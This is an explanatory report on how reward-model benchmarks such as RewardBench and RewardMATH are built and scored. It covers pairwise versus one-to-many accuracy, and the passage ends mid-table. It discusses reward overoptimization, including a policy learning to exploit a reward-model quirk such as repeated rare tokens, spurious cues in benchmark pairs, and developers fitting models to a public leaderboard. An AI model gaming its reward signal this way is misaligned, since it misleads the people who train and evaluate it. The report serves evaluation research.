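# Designing Reward-Model Benchmarks: Single Pairs, One-to-Many Comparisons and Their Validity

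## What reward models do and what a benchmark should tell about them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score for how good the answer is. The score stands in for a judgement of whether people would prefer the answer to another one, or whether it is correct, because such judgements are too slow or expensive to collect in the quantities that training needs. Developers of large language models use these scores mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. The language model whose answers are scored is called the policy.

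Errors in the reward model's scores affect what the policy learns, so the reward model needs its own test. This is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers that people, programs or other models have labelled as better (chosen) or worse (rejected). The tester scores all the answers with the reward model and counts how often the scores agree with the labels. RewardBench, from 2024, was the first benchmark of this kind. The usefulness of the agreement count depends on how developers train reward models and use the scores.

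### Training on pairs

Most people can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, so the training data usually consists of pairs. For example, if the prompt is "What is 17 times 6?" and one answer gives 102 while the other gives 112, an annotator marks the first as chosen. The reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, scores both answers. It might give 1.2 to the right answer and 0.2 to the wrong one.

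The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it in a form equivalent to this one, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected answer:

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

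A gap of 1 in favor of the annotator's choice gives that choice a probability of 73%. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log P$, here 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, and pairs scored in the wrong order influence the adjustment most.

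The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out. A score of 5 on a cooking question and a score of 3 on a physics question therefore don't show which answer is better. More data does not fix this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward approaches the true one only up to an additive constant. To compare several reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first had to shift each model's scores so that the starting policy's answers averaged zero.

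This is why benchmarks compare answers to the same prompt. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. It suits the training method, since the loss also compares two answers at a time. But it ignores the size of the score gap, so a pair that the reward model gets wrong by 0.01 lowers accuracy as much as a pair that it gets wrong by 10.

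### Two ways of using the score

The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The developer draws N answers to a prompt from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The result depends only on which answer ranks first. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, argue that relative order matters more than absolute scores in this setting.

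The other use changes the policy itself, in work on benchmarks most often through proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model, now fixed, scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The algorithm then makes answers that scored above the estimate more likely and those below it less likely, and repeats the cycle with the updated policy. Adding a constant to every score on a prompt has no effect once the value function has learned it, but the size of the gaps between scores still affects how much each answer changes the policy. Consistent with this, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Razin and colleagues that the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's answers affects the result of RLHF, beyond the effect of accuracy.

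PPO left to itself can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty for the distance. The quantity to maximize becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ a fixed copy of the policy from before, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty (Malik and colleagues set it to 0.05). $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In plain words, it measures how differently two models spread their probability over the possible answers. For each answer one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, and then averages these logarithms over the answers that the new policy gives. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that used to answer "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and now answers "yes"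 nine times in ten, has moved by about 0.37 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The value becomes large when the new policy often gives answers that the old one almost never gave.

The penalty is there because the reward model makes errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe the hope that the score is accurate enough near the starting policy to guide it, and that the penalty keeps the policy nearby. Best-of-N sampling also moves the distribution of answers, though by much less. The formula that Gao and colleagues use for its KL divergence, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, gives 1.8 nats for N = 16 and only about 10 nats for N = 60,000. They found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable gain, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between the two methods.

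### Why rare errors matter more than average ones

Unlike a benchmark of random pairs, best-of-N and PPO both search for responses with high scores. The score they optimize is the proxy reward, and the trusted measure of quality it stands in for is the gold reward. Human verdicts or a program that checks the final answer can serve as the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human annotators because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much.

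Searching for high-scoring answers can magnify a rare flaw in a reward model. Suppose a reward model ranks all answers correctly except those with a quirk that lifts their score above everything else, and one in a hundred of the policy's answers has this quirk. Lambert mentions one such quirk, the repetition of rare tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) that happen to raise the score. On a benchmark whose rejected answers come from the same policy, the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by one percentage point. In best-of-16 sampling, at least one of the sixteen answers has the quirk on 15% of prompts, and the reward model then selects an answer that has it. With 64 answers, this happens on 47% of prompts. PPO can make the problem worse, because each update that rewards the quirk makes it more common in the next batch.

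Ordinary noise does damage of a milder kind. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random error. If both are normally distributed, the fraction of any gain in proxy reward that shows up as gold reward is, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real and half comes from picking answers that the proxy happens to overrate. Optimization then raises the gold reward less than the proxy reward, but never lowers it. In their experiments the gold reward rose and then fell, so independent, well-behaved noise cannot be the whole explanation.

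Kwa and colleagues study what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are uncommon but much more common than under a bell curve, as with stock-market returns. They prove that, with such errors, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy and no gain in real quality. Such a policy nearly always behaves as before but occasionally produces a wildly overrated answer. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty lets real quality grow without limit (assuming that quality has no upper bound).

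The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, looked light-tailed on the whole. A direct search for overrated token sequences also found little. Mixing the best one into 1% of answers would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured by arguing that error and quality are not independent, so the features that earn an answer too high a score may also make it a bad answer. If that is right, a benchmark needs rejected answers with those features, and the average size of a reward model's errors is of limited use.

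Overoptimization is the point at which raising the proxy reward further stops raising the gold reward or lowers it. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher proxy rewards even on new prompts, but a higher proxy reward no longer means that the policy is closer to the goal.

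### Two meanings of "robust"

Papers on reward models use the word "robust" for two different properties. Gao and colleagues use "robustness against optimization" to mean how well a reward model holds up as a policy is optimized for higher scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, uses the word in the same sense when it describes RewardMATH, a benchmark for mathematical reward models, as a study of robustness and overoptimization. This report uses the term "robustness under optimization" for this property.

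The other property is robustness to rewording, which is how little a reward model's judgement changes when an answer's wording or format changes but its quality does not. ReWordBench, which Malik and colleagues describe as a test with typos and paraphrases, measures this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls for "statistical robustness" in the benchmark itself, which is closer to what the next paragraphs call reliability.

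A reward model can be robust to rewording but unsuitable for optimization, or the reverse. The imaginary model with the one-in-a-hundred quirk might pass every test with typos and paraphrases, because none of them contains the quirk, and still ruin a PPO run. Conversely, a model that gives a small fixed bonus for bullet points would reverse its preference on many close pairs when the formatting changes. But a policy could collect that bonus only once and would then have to find further reward elsewhere, perhaps in better answers. Results on rewording are therefore evidence about optimization only if someone has shown that the two are linked.

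### What the benchmark is for

Malik and colleagues say that a good benchmark should predict how a reward model performs in use and spare developers the full experiments, which require considerable computation. A PPO run needs the policy, a fixed copy of it, the reward model and usually a value function that is itself a large language model, and a fair comparison may require several runs with different settings. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling but only 17 with PPO. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts and requires no policy training. It is meant to help developers choose among reward models, so its ranking of the models matters more than their percentage scores.

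To do that job, a benchmark needs reliability and validity. A benchmark is reliable if a reward model would score about the same on a new sample of similar prompts and answers. Sample size alone limits reliability. RewardBench 2 tests precise instruction following with 160 prompts, so a reward model that gets 40% of them right has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, assuming the prompts are independent draws. Two reward models a few points apart could easily swap ranks on another 160 prompts.

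A benchmark is valid if its score predicts what its users care about, here the quality of the answers after best-of-N sampling or PPO. Researchers usually check this by downstream correlation. They rank several reward models by benchmark score and by the results of using them, then compare the two rankings, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does for reward models that follow individual users' preferences. Reliability does not guarantee validity. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two generative reward models, which write a justification before giving a verdict, on three benchmarks and found that their scores never differed by more than 0.6 points. They then trained the same policy with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other collapsed. The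 reward model used to train the collapsed policy had scored slightly higher on two of the three benchmarks.

Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reward models' justifications. When its verdict matched the label, the reward model behind the collapse gave unsound reasons in 37 to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20 to 40% for the other model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the models' reasons matched them, so these percentages reflect its biases, although the researchers checked its judgements against human annotators. Because the comparison covers only two reward models, it shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can have opposite outcomes, but not how often this happens.

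A validity check is also only as good as the gold reward it uses. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogues, calls predicting downstream performance a core requirement and tests it with best-of-16 sampling. It measures that performance with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text resembles a reference text, and concedes that this does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate. A high correlation in that test would show that the benchmark predicts resemblance to the reference replies, but not whether it predicts good counselling.

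## What a score on isolated pairs measures

Before 2024, developers usually tested a reward model on held-out pairs from older collections of human preferences. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) noted in *RewardBench* that annotators disagree so often about such pairs that accuracy tops out between 60 and 70%, and that several newer training collections had no test portion. They therefore built a public benchmark of pairs in which one answer is usually better for a reason a person can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other answer.

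Each item in RewardBench is a triple of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The measure is pairwise accuracy, so a model that assigns scores at random gets about 50%.

### Where the pairs come from

The triples fall into four sections, to which Lambert and colleagues added a fifth made of older test sets:

| Section | Pairs | Chosen against rejected answers | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|
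| Chat | 358 | Stronger against weaker chat models, or high against low ratings | 22.2% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Close ratings and trick pairs | 22.2% |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals against harmful answers, and the reverse for harmless prompts | 22.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct against buggy code (984) and correct against faulty mathematics (447) | 22.2% |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Preference labels from four older datasets | 11.1% |

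The first four sections add up to 2,985 pairs. (The paper's appendix gives 2,958, apparently with two digits swapped.)

The easiest pairs compare an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model. In 100 of the Chat pairs, the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B. On AlpacaEval, a public test of chat models, GPT-4 Turbo had won 98% of its comparisons and Alpaca 26%. Another 95 pairs use Llama 2 Chat 70B and Guanaco 13B, which differ in quality but write answers of nearly equal length, 1,790 and 1,774 characters on average. Other pairs come from MT Bench, a set of questions with answers that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. The easiest of these pair an answer rated 10 with one rated 1.

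Chat Hard has MT Bench pairs with closer ratings (7 or 8 against 5 or 6) and 319 trick pairs from LLMBar, a dataset for testing language models as judges. In the largest group of trick pairs, the rejected answer responds to a different but closely related instruction, so it may read well without following the original instruction.

In most Safety pairs the prompt asks for something dangerous or offensive, and the chosen answer refuses. The other 250 prompts only sound dangerous. For example, one asks how to describe an assassination in a novel, and the chosen answer helps while the rejected one refuses. The code pairs in the Reasoning section cover six programming languages. Each pair matches a working function with a buggy version, which often differs by only one or two tokens.

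Lambert and colleagues checked pairs by hand or took them from datasets whose makers had done so. They instructed checkers not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since leaving out hard pairs would make the benchmark artificially easy. They threw out about a tenth of the candidate pairs from MT Bench.

### How the sections become one number

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair has the same weight. In Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues raised the weight of the mathematics pairs until mathematics and code each made up half of the section. For the Prior Sets they took a plain average over the four datasets, whose sizes range from 221 to 9,000 pairs, and gave the section half weight because its labels are noisy and its tasks poorly defined. The final score is then

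$$\frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

ArmoRM, the best model in the paper, got 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on the five sections, which gives 89.0.

These weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and they affect the ranking. One Chat pair counts for as much as five or six code pairs. Including the Prior Sets lowers the scores of models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert and colleagues computed a reward from such a model by comparing the probability it gives an answer with the probability given by a copy from before DPO training. StableLM 2 12B Chat, a DPO model, scored 77.4 overall, below the 79.3 of RM-Mistral-7B, a conventional reward model. Without the Prior Sets, StableLM scores 81.0 and RM-Mistral-7B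 scores 79.8.

The paper's full ranking also mixes two formulas. Some models have no Prior Sets result, so their score is the average of the other four sections. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 88.1 on those four sections, and ArmoRM scores 90.8. The ranking makes this gap look smaller because it lists ArmoRM at 89.0, a score that includes Prior Sets.

The 50% chance level also needs care as a baseline, because a crude rule can beat random guessing. In the Safety section, a rule that always picks the more cautious answer is right on 490 of the 740 pairs, or 66%, without distinguishing dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Some models come close to following this rule. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was right on 93% of the pairs with dangerous requests but only 42% of those with harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

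### What the score estimates

The accuracy on a section estimates a probability:

$$\Pr_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\,\sim\, B}\big[\,r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are its chosen and rejected answers, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $B$ is the benchmark's mix of prompts and answers. The formula gives the chance that the reward model correctly orders a pair drawn from $B$. The overall score is the same chance for a mix of all five sections with the weights above.

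A developer who wants to run best-of-N sampling or PPO needs a different probability, namely that the reward model correctly orders two of the policy's answers to one of the developer's own prompts. The two probabilities need not be close, because accuracy depends on the pairs as much as on the reward model. Suppose again that the score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, here with a standard deviation of 1. The model then orders a pair correctly 98% of the time if the chosen answer is better by 3 units, but only 64% of the time if it is better by half a unit. A GPT-4 Turbo answer paired with an Alpaca answer is probably closer to the first case, and two samples from a single policy will often be closer to the second.

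In RewardBench, the ranking of reward models often changes between easier and harder pairs, because the harder pairs don't lower every model's accuracy by the same amount. Starling-RM-34B got 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard, while Qwen1.5-14B-Chat got 57.3% and 70.2%. On a mix of the two sections, Starling scores higher if fewer than three quarters of the pairs are hard, and Qwen scores higher above that. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on a proportion that the benchmark's designers chose and that won't match the proportion in the outputs of a developer's policy.

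The mix of answers also limits which errors the benchmark can reveal. Lambert and colleagues drew their answers from people and from the chat models of 2023 and early 2024. PPO makes text that the reward model overrates more common, and that text may be of a kind that none of these sources produced. Their paper lists the relation between benchmark results and later training as an open question.

### The mathematics subset

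The 447 mathematics pairs are the best-documented case of a misleading mix. The problems come from MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and the chosen answers are its human-written reference solutions. The rejected answers come from PRM800K, in which human annotators judged the individual steps of a fine-tuned GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems. Lambert and colleagues kept only problems on which the model had made an error.

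A person wrote every chosen solution and a language model wrote every rejected one, so any habit that distinguishes the two kinds of author also reveals the label. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, object that the two sides have "different representations". People often skip steps that a language model writes out. According to *AceMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics, human-written solutions are typically shorter and less detailed than machine-generated ones. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also relays the observation that the correct solutions in this subset consistently have fewer steps than the incorrect ones.

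The format of the final answer is another cue. Reference solutions in MATH put the answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, while solutions in PRM800K typically put it under the heading `# Answer`. For 17 times 6, the example from the previous section, the chosen solution might be a single line ending in `\boxed{102}`, while the rejected one might have several lines of working and end with `# Answer` and 112. One can use these differences to pick the right solution without doing the multiplication.

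Consider a scoring rule that gives one point to any answer with a box and ignores everything else. Let $c$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has a box. The rule wins all of those and, with ties broken by coin flip, half of the remaining ones, so its accuracy is

$$c + \frac{1 - c}{2}$$

With $c$ at 0.9, this comes to 95%. Since mathematics makes up a ninth of the final score, the rule would score five points higher overall than guessing on the subset would. That is about the gap between sixth and fourteenth place in the paper's table of the best open models. A rule that rewards brevity would have a similar effect if the chosen solution is nearly always the shorter one.

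Real reward models are not trained on the benchmark's labels, so a cue helps them only if their training happened to give them a matching tendency. With the opposite tendency, they should score far below 50%. The published results show both patterns. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95.1% on mathematics, while GPT-4 Turbo as a judge scored 67.3%. On code, where the two answers in a pair look almost the same, the small model averaged 60% and GPT-4 Turbo 98%. GPT-4 Turbo may differ because it gives its verdicts in words. But RM-Mistral-7B, which outputs scores and has about five times as many parameters as the small model, scored 60.2% on mathematics.

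An older OpenAssistant model was right on 4.3% of the mathematics pairs, about 19 of 447. Unless many of its scores were ties, reversing every verdict would make it one of the best models on the subset. If the mathematics were merely too hard for the model, its accuracy should be near 50%, and random guessing would almost never give less than 40%. Some feature must therefore distinguish the correct solutions from the incorrect ones, and this model gives higher scores to the incorrect ones. Length is a plausible candidate, since many reward models score longer answers higher.

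Lambert and colleagues knew about that tendency and selected pairs in which the chosen answer would be about as long as the rejected one or shorter, so that a reward model could not win by favoring length. In the mathematics subset, however, this precaution helps a model that favors short solutions. They also warned that answer formats in the Reasoning section might contain spurious correlations.

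The results do not show which cue accounts for the scores, because length, number of steps and formatting vary together in these pairs. On the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, Kim and colleagues report that the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell below RewardBench's lowest-ranked model on RewardMATH, their replacement for the subset. But RewardMATH changed both the number and style of rejected solutions, so the drop has more than one possible cause.

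Kim and colleagues also cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong. The error rate among the 447 pairs may differ, because the annotators judged steps, and a solution with a mislabeled step can still be correctly labeled as a whole. If the "rejected" solution were correct in a fifth of the pairs, a perfect judge of correctness would have no reason to prefer either solution in those pairs. It would win about half of them and score about 90% overall. ArmoRM scored 98.7%. Either the selection and checking of pairs removed most of the faulty ones, or the top models win such pairs for reasons other than correctness.

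### Saturation and signs of fitting to the test

Parts of RewardBench were nearly solved when its paper came out. Of the 20 best open models, 13 scored 95% or more on Chat. ArmoRM scored 96.9% there and the model ranked just below it overall scored 98.3%, a difference of five pairs. *AceMath* describes accuracy on mathematics as "saturated" at above 95% and suggests that differences between human and machine style partly explain it. When most models get nearly every pair right, a section adds little but noise to the ranking. Chat Hard still separated the models, with scores between 47% and 77% among the same 20.

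Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 largely from new prompts, and leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Much of that drop could come from the change in format rather than from inflated scores on the original. In most of RewardBench 2, the reward model must pick one correct answer out of four, so the chance level is 25% instead of 50%. If the comparisons were independent, a model that wins 90% of single comparisons would rank the correct answer above all three rejected ones only 73% of the time, a drop of 17 points with no change in difficulty. The comparisons share the same chosen answer, which makes the expected drop smaller, and the new prompts may well be harder. The 20-point drop alone is not enough to determine how much each factor contributes.

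Malik and colleagues plotted scores on both benchmarks for reward models they had trained and for existing models from other developers. They found that the two scores agreed less for the outside models, and read this as a sign of possible "metric capture", meaning that developers had begun to work toward higher scores on the first benchmark, RewardBench, instead of the ability it is meant to measure. The RewardBench leaderboard is public, and a developer who tries ten mixtures of training data and releases the model with the highest score has fitted that model to the test, even if no test item was in the training data. Some test items may also have entered the training data by accident, since many of the prompts come from well-known evaluations, a risk that Lambert and colleagues had mentioned.

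The evidence is suggestive of overfitting, but other explanations also fit. Malik and colleagues trained their own models with one software library, on two mixtures of preference data and combinations of them. The scores of such similar models would tend to agree across two benchmarks anyway. Outside models come from many teams using different methods, which alone could weaken the agreement. Many models also score near the top of the first benchmark, where differences of a point or two are mostly noise, and this could weaken the agreement further. A cleaner test would check whether RewardBench gains across one developer's successive models carried over to new pairs made in the same way. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues also suspect, in *reWordBench*, that overfitting explains part of the recent gains on standard benchmarks.

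### What pairs are still good for

Most of the flaws in the mathematics subset come from how its answers were sourced, and better sourcing can fix them without giving up pairs. *RM-Bench* (2024), for example, takes both answers in each pair from the same language model. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* turned RewardMATH back into a pairwise test by drawing one incorrect solution at random for each of its 483 problems. The paper's method, which gives a language-model judge access to outside tools, beat ordinary judges by a wider margin on these pairs than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The new method's result comes from a single run, but it suggests that pairs of better-matched solutions can still distinguish between strong judges. A developer can go further and sample pairs from the policy that the reward model will train, which removes the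 mismatch described above as long as the policy stays close to its starting point.

Pairs also take little work to build and little compute to score. Each needs only one rejected answer, and many existing datasets already contain suitable pairs, such as buggy and working versions of the same function. Running RewardBench took Lambert and colleagues about 12 hours per model on Nvidia A100 hardware. Because developers train reward models on pairs, they can hold out some of their own data and compare accuracy on the training and test pairs, which makes ordinary overfitting easy to spot.

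For matters of taste, a pair may be the most that annotators can label reliably. A reader can say which of two poems is better, but nobody can certify that one poem is correct and nine others are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many rejected solutions were easier to gather in mathematics because correctness determines what people prefer there. In Malik and colleagues' overview of benchmarks, Preference Proxy Evaluations (2024) uses pairs for human preferences and larger sets of answers for tasks with checkable results. But preference benchmarks can also go beyond pairs, as RMB does in the same overview.

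A pairwise test can also reveal serious problems within hours. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models fell to about the level of random guessing when they computed the reward with the wrong reference model, the earlier copy that supplies the comparison probabilities. The same mistake could waste an entire PPO run. The Safety section also identified models that often favored answering dangerous prompts, which a developer would want to know before using one as a reward. Zephyr 7B Gemma, for example, favored the helpful answer on 92% of the prompts that only sound dangerous but favored the refusal on just 25% of the dangerous ones.

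A low score, however, is informative only if the pairs are sound. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 40.6% on the mathematics subset and between 72 and 83% on each of the six programming languages. The wrong solutions in the mathematics subset are also longer and more detailed, so the low score there may reflect a preference for length and detail rather than a worse-than-chance ability to judge solutions.

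## Comparing one correct answer with many wrong ones

A pairwise benchmark usually has only one wrong answer per prompt, although a policy can go wrong in many ways. Best-of-N sampling returns a wrong answer if even one scores above every correct answer. RewardMATH, which Kim and colleagues released in October 2024, therefore compares one correct solution to each mathematics problem with nine incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues present the design as a guard against hasty generalization, which is drawing a conclusion from too few cases.

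### Scoring one item by hand

Take the question "What is 17 times 6?" again, now with nine wrong answers. Some come from familiar slips, such as adding the numbers (23) or forgetting to carry (62). Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Final answer | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 96 | 1.4 | 2 |
| **102 (correct)** | **1.2** | **3** |
| 119 | 0.9 | 4 |
| 85 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 112 | 0.2 | 6 |
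| 62 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 642 | −0.4 | 8 |
| 23 | −0.8 | 9 |
| 11 | −1.3 | 10 |

The correct answer scores higher than seven of the nine wrong ones, so pairwise accuracy on this item is 78%. One-to-many accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Two wrong answers score higher here, so the item counts as a failure. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit by averaging 1 divided by the correct answer's rank over all prompts. The correct answer ranks third here, so this item contributes 1/3.

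If the model ranks the correct answer first on a second prompt, its one-to-many accuracy over the two prompts is 50%, its MRR is 0.67 and its pairwise accuracy is 89%. MRR depends mostly on the top places. A fall from first to second lowers a prompt's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while a fall from ninth to tenth lowers it by about 0.01.

A pairwise benchmark would contain only one of these nine pairs. If it contained the pair from the earlier example, 102 against 112, the model would get full marks. Only the pairs with 108 and 96 expose the problem, so a randomly chosen pair would miss it seven times out of nine.

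The chance level falls as wrong answers are added. A reward model that scores at random is equally likely to put the chosen answer in any place, so it ranks that answer first 50% of the time in a pair, 25% in RewardBench 2's sets of four, and 10% against nine wrong answers. Its MRR on ten answers is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, which is 0.29. The 10% is much higher than the 0.2% chance of winning nine independent coin flips because all nine comparisons share the same chosen answer, and if that answer happens to get a high score, it tends to win all nine.

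### Two models with 95% pairwise accuracy

The same dependence explains why pairwise accuracy does not determine one-to-many accuracy. Suppose two reward models each get 95% of comparisons right on a benchmark with 100 prompts and nine wrong answers per prompt. Each model then gets 45 of the 900 comparisons wrong, and its one-to-many accuracy depends on how many prompts those 45 errors fall on.

One-to-many accuracy is highest when the losses fall on as few prompts as possible. Each prompt can have at most nine losses, so 45 losses must involve at least five prompts. If the model loses every comparison on five prompts and wins all the others, its one-to-many accuracy is 95% over the 100 prompts.

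In the worst case, every loss falls on a different prompt. The model fails on 45 prompts, each time because of one overrated wrong answer, and its one-to-many accuracy is 55%. This is the union bound from probability theory, which says that the chance of at least one loss cannot exceed the sum of the chances of the individual losses. For pairwise accuracy $p$ and $k$ wrong answers per prompt, one-to-many accuracy $A$ must lie in the range

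$$1 - k(1-p) \;\le\; A \;\le\; p$$

Between these extremes, the result depends on how losses are related. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of winning all nine is $0.95^9$, or 63%.

A more realistic assumption is that the scores themselves are independent and normally distributed. Let the rejected answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the chosen answer's score have mean $d$ and the same standard deviation. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the chosen answer wins one comparison with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this to 0.95 gives $d = 1.645 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.33$. When the chosen answer gets the score $s$, each rejected answer falls below it with probability $\Phi(s)$, and all nine do so with probability $\Phi(s)^9$. Averaging over the possible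 values of $s$, with $\varphi$ as the normal density, gives

$$A = \int \varphi(s - d)\,\Phi(s)^9\, ds \approx 0.77$$

When the chosen answer gets its average score of 2.33, it beats all nine rejected answers 91% of the time. When it scores one standard deviation lower, it beats all nine only 42% of the time. Losses therefore cluster on prompts where the chosen answer scored badly, so the model fails on fewer prompts than it would if losses were independent.

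| How the 45 losses fall | Prompts with a loss | Losses on each such prompt | One-to-many accuracy | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same prompts | 5 | 9 | 95% | 0.96 |
| Normal scores, equal spread | 23 | 1.9 | 77% | 0.86 |
| Independent comparisons | 37 | 1.2 | 63% | 0.80 |
| Each on a different prompt | 45 | 1 | 55% | 0.78 |

A developer who drew these ten answers and kept the highest-scoring one would get a wrong answer on 5 prompts with the first model and on 45 with the last. A benchmark with one randomly chosen pair per prompt cannot distinguish these models, however many prompts it has, because both score the wrong answer higher in 5% of such pairs. The results for all nine pairs per prompt do show the difference, but averaging them hides it, while one-to-many accuracy preserves it.

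One-to-many accuracy, though, depends on both how many comparisons a model loses and how those losses are spread across prompts. With nine wrong answers per prompt, a score of 77% is compatible with any pairwise accuracy from 77% to 97%. Both figures are needed to tell whether a model ranks many wrong answers above the correct one on a few prompts, or only one or two on many prompts.

### How RewardMATH works

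RewardMATH takes its 483 problems from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH that also supplied RewardBench's mathematics pairs. Each problem has ten solutions, one correct and nine incorrect. Kim and colleagues replaced the human reference solution with a step-by-step version written by a language model, so that the correct solution would look more like the incorrect ones, which came from several other models.

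Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reused this format and described it in more detail. For the rewriting, they told GPT-4o to regenerate the given solution in its own way and solve the problem step by step. The nine wrong solutions to each problem came from a pool of eleven models, ranging from GPT-4o to small open models such as Qwen1.5-7B, and no model supplied more than 13% of the wrong solutions.

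One problem in the 2025 paper is to find the smallest positive $k$ that makes $240k$ a perfect cube. Since $240 = 2^4 \cdot 3 \cdot 5$, the missing factors are $2^2 \cdot 3^2 \cdot 5^2$, and the answer is 900. The wrong solutions fail in different ways. GPT-3.5 divides where it should multiply and gets 120. Gemma 2 27B correctly states that the exponent of 2 must rise to 6 but leaves out the factor $2^2$ and gets 225. WizardMath 7B sets up a garbled condition on the exponents and answers 3. A reward model that detects one of these mistakes may still miss the others.

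The rewriting does not always change a solution much. GPT-4o's version of the correct solution to this problem still has two short steps, like the human original, while WizardMath's wrong solution has eight. A reward model's preference for long solutions would therefore still affect the result on this item, but by lowering the score instead of raising it.

### Scores and reversals

The 2025 paper gives scores for 14 reward models on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the one-against-nine format, and a third set, here called matched pairs. Each matched pair uses the rewritten correct solution and one wrong solution from the same mixed pool. The last column of the table below shows how often best-of-64 sampling from MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, led to a correct answer on MATH500. All figures are percentages.

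| Reward model | RewardBench mathematics | Matched pairs | One against nine | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One score per solution* | | | | |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 94.9 | 75.1 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 89.3 | 68.9 | 24.4 | 39.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 67.5 | 20.5 | 37.8 |
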